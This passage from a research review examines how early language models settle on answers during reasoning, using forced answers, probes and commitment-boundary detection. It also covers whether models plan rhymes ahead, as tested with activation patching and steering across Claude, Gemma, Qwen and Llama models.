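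Finally, they used the forecasts before the text was finished. At each step the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the program kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of requests the model complied with rose from 70.2 to 89.5 percent when selecting in one direction and fell to 29.0 percent when selecting in the other. This procedure doesn't require knowing where the response will end, so the alignment effect can't explain its success.

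### What the model would answer if stopped

Forced answering takes much less compute than resampling, where each continuation may run to thousands of tokens. As *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes it, the researcher cuts the reasoning after a given step, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. Doing this after every step gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

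A forced answer may differ from the one the model would eventually give. Zhou and colleagues measured both from the same prefixes. They took 90 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a correct forced answer to a math problem and inserted a sentence that called the earlier work wrong and gave a false answer. Forced answers right after that sentence were correct only 32.2 percent of the time. When the model could continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence. Forced answers alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the sentence had often changed the model's eventual answer.

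A forced early answer can also differ from the final answer in undisturbed runs. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports 684 runs by two models on three benchmarks, with forced answers taken along the way until they agreed with one another. They agreed in 679 runs, half the time within the first tenth of the text. When the forced answers first agreed, they were correct in 27.5 percent of cases, while the finished runs were correct in 85.2 percent. So in more than half of the runs, the model must have later changed an answer that had looked stable.

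The researchers also compared two wordings of the request for an answer, using both at the same 46,360 positions. The two wordings produced correct answers about equally often, but early in a run they often produced different answers. If the model already had a fixed answer by then, the wording should have made little difference.

Early answers that are correct seem to last much better. Zhou and colleagues identified 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model first gave a correct answer when forced to, without looking at how the runs ended. They then sampled four new continuations from each point. All four kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and the average loss was 3.6 percentage points.

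In 12 of the 379 cases, the original run ended in a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 prefixes kept the right answer 47.9 percent of the time, so the outcome was still about even at that point. Someone looking back from the original endings might wrongly suppose that the model was already heading toward a wrong answer.

Plots of forced-answer accuracy against token count can mislead because runs drop out as they finish. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among the runs still going fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found a total gain of 20.0 points when they followed the same runs from one checkpoint to the next. The curve fell because most of the runs that finished, and so left the average, were correct.

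### Early answers on easy questions

Boppana and colleagues compared a probe, forced answers and a text monitor at the same positions in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the probe to predict the final answer from randomly chosen prefixes, so it had to do so without information about how much text was still to come. The monitor was another language model that read the reasoning so far and named the option the first model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if it couldn't identify one.

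Each prefix had only one continuation, the one the model actually wrote. That is enough to train and test a forecast across many questions, since each ending is one draw from the outcome distribution, but not to estimate the distribution for any single prefix.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the first step of the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Averaged over all positions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88 percent of the time on MMLU and 68 percent on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers had trained it on MMLU, so imperfect transfer might explain some of the difference. But forced answers, which require no training, showed the same pattern.

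Time-locking alone should not produce high accuracy at the start of a long run. Its effect is strongest just before the output and fades with distance, as in the example of the writer wavering between A and B. For accuracy to stay high back to the first token of the reasoning, the signal would have to last the whole run, and a signal that lasts from the prompt to the answer does predict the answer. The first token is also the same place in every run, regardless of where the answer comes. The middle of these plots is more open to the effect, because positions there are set as a share of the finished text, whose length is known only once the run ends.

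The slow rise on GPQA-Diamond is harder to interpret. It could reflect answers that form gradually, sudden changes at different times in different runs, or reasoning text that narrows the options for any reader. The monitor's score rose along with the others, which fits the last explanation.

The monitor's delay on MMLU does not show that the text lacked clues. The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it was meant to name an option only once the model had indicated its choice. A capable text-only reader might have predicted that choice sooner, perhaps from the question alone.

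In the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced-answer accuracy fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's accuracy did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may rely too heavily on the calculation it was doing.

A confident forecast can also be wrong. On a question about Python, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 gave option B the highest probability from the start and reached 90 percent confidence after the model went through all the options. At step 38 the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, not Python 2, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. Resampling from before that step would have shown how often the model made this correction.

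Still, the early signal on MMLU was usable in real time. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97 percent of the original accuracy and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

### Dating a sudden jump in a single run

Averaging over runs can make sudden changes look gradual, so *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* examines each run separately. The researchers gave three models math, logic and science problems, forced an answer after every sentence, took the most likely one, and recorded the model's confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

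In the median run of gpt-oss-20b on competition math, the largest rise in confidence in the forced answer was 4.6 times the second largest. A steady climb would give a ratio near 1, so in these runs confidence usually rose in one step. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens for Gemma-4-26B, depending on the task, and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

In a math problem, a sudden rise could occur because the model works out and writes down the final number in the sentence at the boundary. After that, the model only has to copy the number when forced to answer. The date would be right, but it would mark something visible in the text.

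The definition also relies on hindsight, because at any given sentence nobody can know whether a larger rise is still to come. Suppose confidence jumps from 0 to 80 percent, falls to 10, and later jumps to 95. The second rise is larger, so the boundary goes there, after the earlier reversal. The researchers report that confidence stayed high after the boundary in all their runs, but placing the boundary at the largest rise makes this result more likely.

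They also left out runs in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and runs in which confidence rose by less than 50 points between no reasoning and full reasoning. This removes the runs in which the answer was settled at the prompt, so the typical boundary across all runs is probably earlier than in the runs they kept. Boppana and colleagues found that early answers depended mainly on how hard the questions were. Here the model family mattered more, possibly because many of the easiest cases were left out.

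To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, the researchers altered numbers in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b by small amounts and forced a new answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward the conclusion that the later text is redundant. Altering the later numbers left the whole earlier part intact, but the condition with altered earlier numbers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model could not detect the errors. Keeping the original ending in both conditions would have been fairer. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28 percent of the answers, so the later text could still influence the result.

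The researchers then trained a probe to detect the boundary from hidden states as the text unfolds. It raised an alarm after two consecutive sentences that it classified as having reached the final answer. They trained it on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and also tested it on three other sets:

| Model and test problems | Detected | Early alarm | Missed | Median delay, share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
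| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 3–23% |
| Gemma-4-26B, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-26B, other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 25–36% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% |

Rates per run are more useful than accuracy per sentence, because a probe has many chances to be wrong in each run. If it had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each sentence, it would raise at least one false alarm in 39 percent of runs with 50 sentences before the boundary. Requiring two alarms in a row lowers this rate but delays detection. The median delays in the table are long, at 19 or 30 percent of the run, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a detection as an alarm within two sentences of the boundary.

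The labels come from forced answers, so the table shows how well the probe reproduces the forced-answer procedure. Some early alarms may be correct forecasts, if nearly all ordinary continuations from that point would have given the same answer. Some detections may be premature, if ordinary continuations from that point would still have given different answers. Sampling continuations at each alarm would tell these cases apart, but the researchers leave sampling-based versions of their method to future work. The rates also cover only runs in which confidence rose, so they don't show how often the probe would raise an alarm in a run that never settles.

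Stopping the model at the alarm shows how the errors affect accuracy. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b after a single positive sentence kept 89 percent of its full accuracy and saved 39 percent of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five positive sentences in a row kept 98 percent of the accuracy and saved 26 percent of the tokens. On logic puzzles, the two-sentence rule lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 percent and saved only 6 percent of the tokens.

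## Intervening before the word is written

A probe that predicts the outcome from unfinished text may be picking up information that the model never uses, so the last check is to intervene on the hidden states. Most of this work uses rhyming couplets. The line break is a convenient cue-locked position because the model hasn't started the second line, so an effect there can't come from time-locking.

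### Patching and steering

Ma and Rui worked with pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". Activation patching on such a pair goes like this:

1. Run the model on the "fear" line and store the hidden state at one position, such as the line break, after one layer.
2. Run the model on the "fright" line, but replace the hidden state at the same position and layer with the stored one.
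3. Let the model finish the couplet, and repeat this many times with sampling.
4. Count how often the ending rhymes with "fear", and compare this with runs in which nothing was replaced.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Maar and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states over 85 first lines ending in one rhyme family, such as "-ight", and subtracted the average for another family. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state at a single token.

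Other studies use directions from a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces part of the model's computation with many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds its own direction to the hidden state, so a researcher can suppress a feature for "rabbit" and inject one for "green".

Patching uses a state that the model itself produced, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength. But the patched state carries over everything that differs between the two texts, so the texts should be nearly identical. Steering isolates a single property better, but its result depends on the direction and strength the researcher chooses.

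### What has to change

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that the representation of the planned word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write a suitable lead-up. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation has not shaped the lead-up and this is not backward planning.

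Nainani and colleagues use a different pair of criteria. First, a later word has to be among those the feature most directly makes more likely. Second, subtracting the feature's direction at an earlier token has to change the next token, change at least one token between it and the later word, and remove the later word from the text.

The two definitions can disagree about the same line. Hanna and Ameisen require the lead-up to suit the planned word, while Nainani and colleagues only require it to change. An intervention that disrupts the whole line would also change the lead-up and remove the word, so Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" if the altered text is nonsense. They also use this label if the planned word already appears in the prompt. Their criteria may also miss some plans, such as one for a rhyme sound without a particular word, or one that leaves the next token unchanged.

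They applied these criteria to Gemma-2-2B, the model that improvised on the carrot couplet. Its second line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. On 60 Python tasks that the model could solve, they found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and no clear verdict in the rest. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When they subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

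### The line break in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break after "grab it". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The words before the rhyme changed too, and they suit the new ending, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

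They also tested whether the position of the intervention mattered by suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made Claude end its line with that word in 70 percent of cases.

The position test covers a single poem, and researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat it because the model and its transcoder are private. The 70 percent figure measures how often Claude writes toward a planned word that someone has inserted, not how often it forms such a plan on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some or Claude doesn't always plan.

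### Readable in many models, effective in few

Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in three families of open models, using 1,200 couplets. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word at the end of the second line, on average eight tokens after the line break. The probes did far better at the line break than at the same distance in general text, where they had only matched guessing from word frequencies.

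They also did better at the line break than at the first tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. Time-locking would instead make accuracy rise toward the output. The advantage of the line break over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it went from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clear only in the larger models.

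However, the last word of the first line largely determines the rhyme, and the line break can attend to that word. As Ma and Rui point out, the probe may have found information that had collected there without any later use. They therefore patched the hidden states at both positions. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the states in every layer at once:

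| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Patching one layer at a time there had its largest effect, .63 (interval .48 to .78), at layer 33. The effect of patching the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, just as the effect at the line break rose, so the model seems to move the rhyme from the last word to the line break at about that depth.

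Five attention heads, the units that carry information between positions, carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui changed only what those five heads brought to the line break, and the next line took the new rhyme 57 percent of the time. Changing random sets of heads had no effect. These figures come from five pairs of lines, and the rate for single pairs at the peak layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Steering, which they tested on many more lines, gave consistent results, with rates of 85 to 95 percent at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and almost zero in the other two large models.

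A failed patch at the line break doesn't rule out a plan, because the model may store it at the last word of the first line, which the patch leaves intact. A successful patch at that last word doesn't establish a plan either, because a model without one could still use that word to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. Replacing the hidden state at "fright" with the one for "fear" would change the rhyme in both cases, but only a model that plans would also change the words before the rhyme to suit it.

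### A spike next to the output

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, originally reported that Claude's position effect also occurs in two small open models. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth stopped just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" jumped to 0.457 at the last token of the prompt, right before the missing word, and stayed near 0.00000005 everywhere else, including at the line break. On a plot, this looks just like the result from Claude, even though the effective position is different. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note correcting the claim.

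*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) then examined why the spike appears there, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and several open transcoders. Of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effect peaked at the last token.

Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token. Jacopin replaced the rhyme feature with ten randomly chosen features in each of three models and measured how much each one raised the probability of the word it promotes most. All ten peaked at the last token in Gemma-2-2B, nine did in Llama-3.2-1B, and six did in Qwen3-0.6B. The rest had no peak anywhere. In Gemma and Llama, though, the random features had much weaker effects than the rhyme feature. No random feature in Gemma raised its word's probability above 0.000004, while the rhyme feature reached 0.48. In Llama,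 the figures were 0.003 and 0.85. In Qwen, the rhyme feature's effect was only four times that of the strongest random feature, so that model gives little evidence of an effect specific to rhyme.

The last position has this advantage because the model computes the next word directly from the hidden state there. A change at an earlier position has to reach the last one through attention, and a change made there in the final layer can't reach it at all, because no attention follows. Interventions are therefore biased toward the output event too, but a sweep of them across positions can make a decision look too late, whereas time-locking can make it look too early. Han and colleagues' state swap also took place right before a name, where interventions tend to work best.

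This bias can't explain the result from Claude, because the effective position there was several words before the rhyme. But the two studies found their features differently. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished line and traced which features had contributed to its last word. Jacopin searched for features whose directions point at rhyming words, which favors features that push a word directly into the output. None of the features Jacopin suppressed was active at the last token, so "suppressing" them there removed nothing and acted as a second push.

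A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model no need to plan ahead. Jacopin therefore cut the poems at the line break before the fourth line, steered there, and let the models write the whole line. In Gemma-2-2B, the injected word "around" came first in 703 of 720 lines, and in none without steering. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." Steering changed the next word, but the line still ended in the original rhyme.

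The number of lines that ended in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this count includes lines that merely repeat "around" at the end. Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but even the original count shows no effect close to the 70 percent reported for Claude.

### Replacing the whole state

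All these steering tests depend on having the right features. Jacopin's last experiment avoids that dependence by patching the entire hidden state at the line break in Gemma-2-2B, in every layer. The two poems in each pair were identical except for the last word of the third line. The patch moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 fourth lines, compared with 4 at baseline. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

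The original rhyme appeared in only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines, because the model often doesn't rhyme at all. Even a perfect patch might therefore redirect only about 28 percent of the lines. Jacopin calculates that the experiment could have detected a redirection rate of 1.4 percent, about a twentieth of that maximum. This is good evidence that the line break has little or no influence on the rhyme in Gemma-2-2B. The hidden states at the line break did differ between the paired poems, so they contained information about the third line's last word that the model did not use for the rhyme.

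The controls Jacopin describes show that the patch has no effect when it should have none, for example when a poem receives its own hidden state. It would have been useful to patch the last word of the third line as well. Doing so changed the rhyme in most of Ma and Rui's models, so it could have confirmed that patching can change the rhyme in this one. The result covers only one model, because Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to be worth testing.

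### A planned word and its article

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds of planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, the model has to prepare only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant".

The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and accuracy rose steadily across the sizes in between. Smaller models could sometimes determine the coming word without fitting the earlier words to it. For example, they could work out how many dogs were left in a story problem and still write "there are 1 dog".

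They then altered the features that represent the planned word. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely in models that had chosen it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in models that had failed to choose it, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Doing the same with random features did not make "an" more likely.

The direction for "accountant" might resemble the direction for "an", so that boosting one directly boosts the other. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen held all other features constant, which left only the direct effect. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, such as those that promote the article. This is evidence of backward planning, but only from a word to the one immediately before it.

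### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different rhyme. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This is a sizable effect, since the largest model rhymes only about 60 percent of the time without intervention, and it counts as forward planning.

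Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen tested whether those words suited the new ending. They took each second line with and without steering, removed its last word, and had the model complete both versions while they steered it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had been building up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that version. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both. When they gave the model the steered line but switched the steering off, it returned to the original rhyme almost 60 percent of the time.

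Tracing the features suggests that the models don't need a plan at the line break. They write most of the second line without much reference to the rhyme. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then become active and make the model attend back to the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward.

In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features that promote a specific word shortly before it appears, such as "night" ahead of "in the night". When they boosted such features in the middle of children's stories, these models more often wrote a fitting phrase containing the word. The features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly they boosted the features.

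Maar and colleagues are more positive about backward planning. They steered 23 models toward a new rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one, except for the models that rhymed worst. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

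To test the words leading up to the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. The remaining text doesn't show that the word has to rhyme, but every model still chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to a word from the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led to a word from their original family.

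Both studies include Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different conclusions. Two differences between their tests could help explain them. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while comparing the two lead-ups, and a strong push toward the new rhyme could hide a modest contribution from the words. When they turned it off, the first line was still there to suggest the original rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test is more sensitive to what the words contribute.

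But their test can't show how early the preparation began. Only the last word is missing, so a model could pass by choosing "golden" just before "light", without preparing anything at the line break. The choice of "golden" might not even involve the rhyme. Steering toward "-ight" may also shift the subject toward light and night, and the model might then choose "golden" because it fits the current phrase, which Wu and colleagues would call a breadcrumb.

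Evidence from inside Gemma-2-9B fits a plan that takes effect late in the line. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but mostly influence the next word at a few points, usually near its end. In one couplet, the model normally continued "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick", to rhyme with "brick", but steering changed the continuation to "sun and rain". Replacing only those two heads' outputs in the unsteered model with their steered outputs recovered 59 to 93 percent of the effect in four such examples. The model therefore seems to prepare the rhyme a few words ahead, which is close to what Hanna and Ameisen call local planning.

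### Why the line break matters in some models

The studies agree better about where interventions work than about what to call planning:

| Model | Study and method | Effect on the rhyme at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues, transcoder steering | Strong |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ma and Rui, patching and steering; Maar and colleagues, steering | Strong |
| Gemma-2-9B | Maar and colleagues, steering | Strong |
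| Gemma-3, 1B to 12B | Ma and Rui, patching | Little or none |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Ma and Rui, patching | Little or none |
| Llama-3, 1B to 70B | Ma and Rui, patching | Little or none |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jacopin, patching and transcoder steering | None detected |

Model size seems to matter within a family. In both generations of Gemma, the line break has a strong effect in a larger model and little or none in a smaller one. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not, despite having almost eight times as many parameters.

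Differences in how models split text into tokens may contribute. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as a single token, while Gemma gives the line break its own token, which might make that token a more convenient place to store a rhyme. Having a separate token isn't enough by itself, since the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way and don't store the rhyme there. Training data and methods also differ between families, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

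The choice of method matters least for Gemma-3-27B, where patching and steering both worked even though two teams used different sets of lines. It matters more when comparing Claude with the small open models, because the studies differ in the model, the transcoder, the way of finding features and the prompts. Patching needs no transcoder, so Anthropic could run Ma and Rui's test on Claude and get a figure comparable with those for the open models. Maar and colleagues' fill-in test would show how far ahead of the rhyme the preparation begins if it removed more of the line, for example the last three or four words instead of one.
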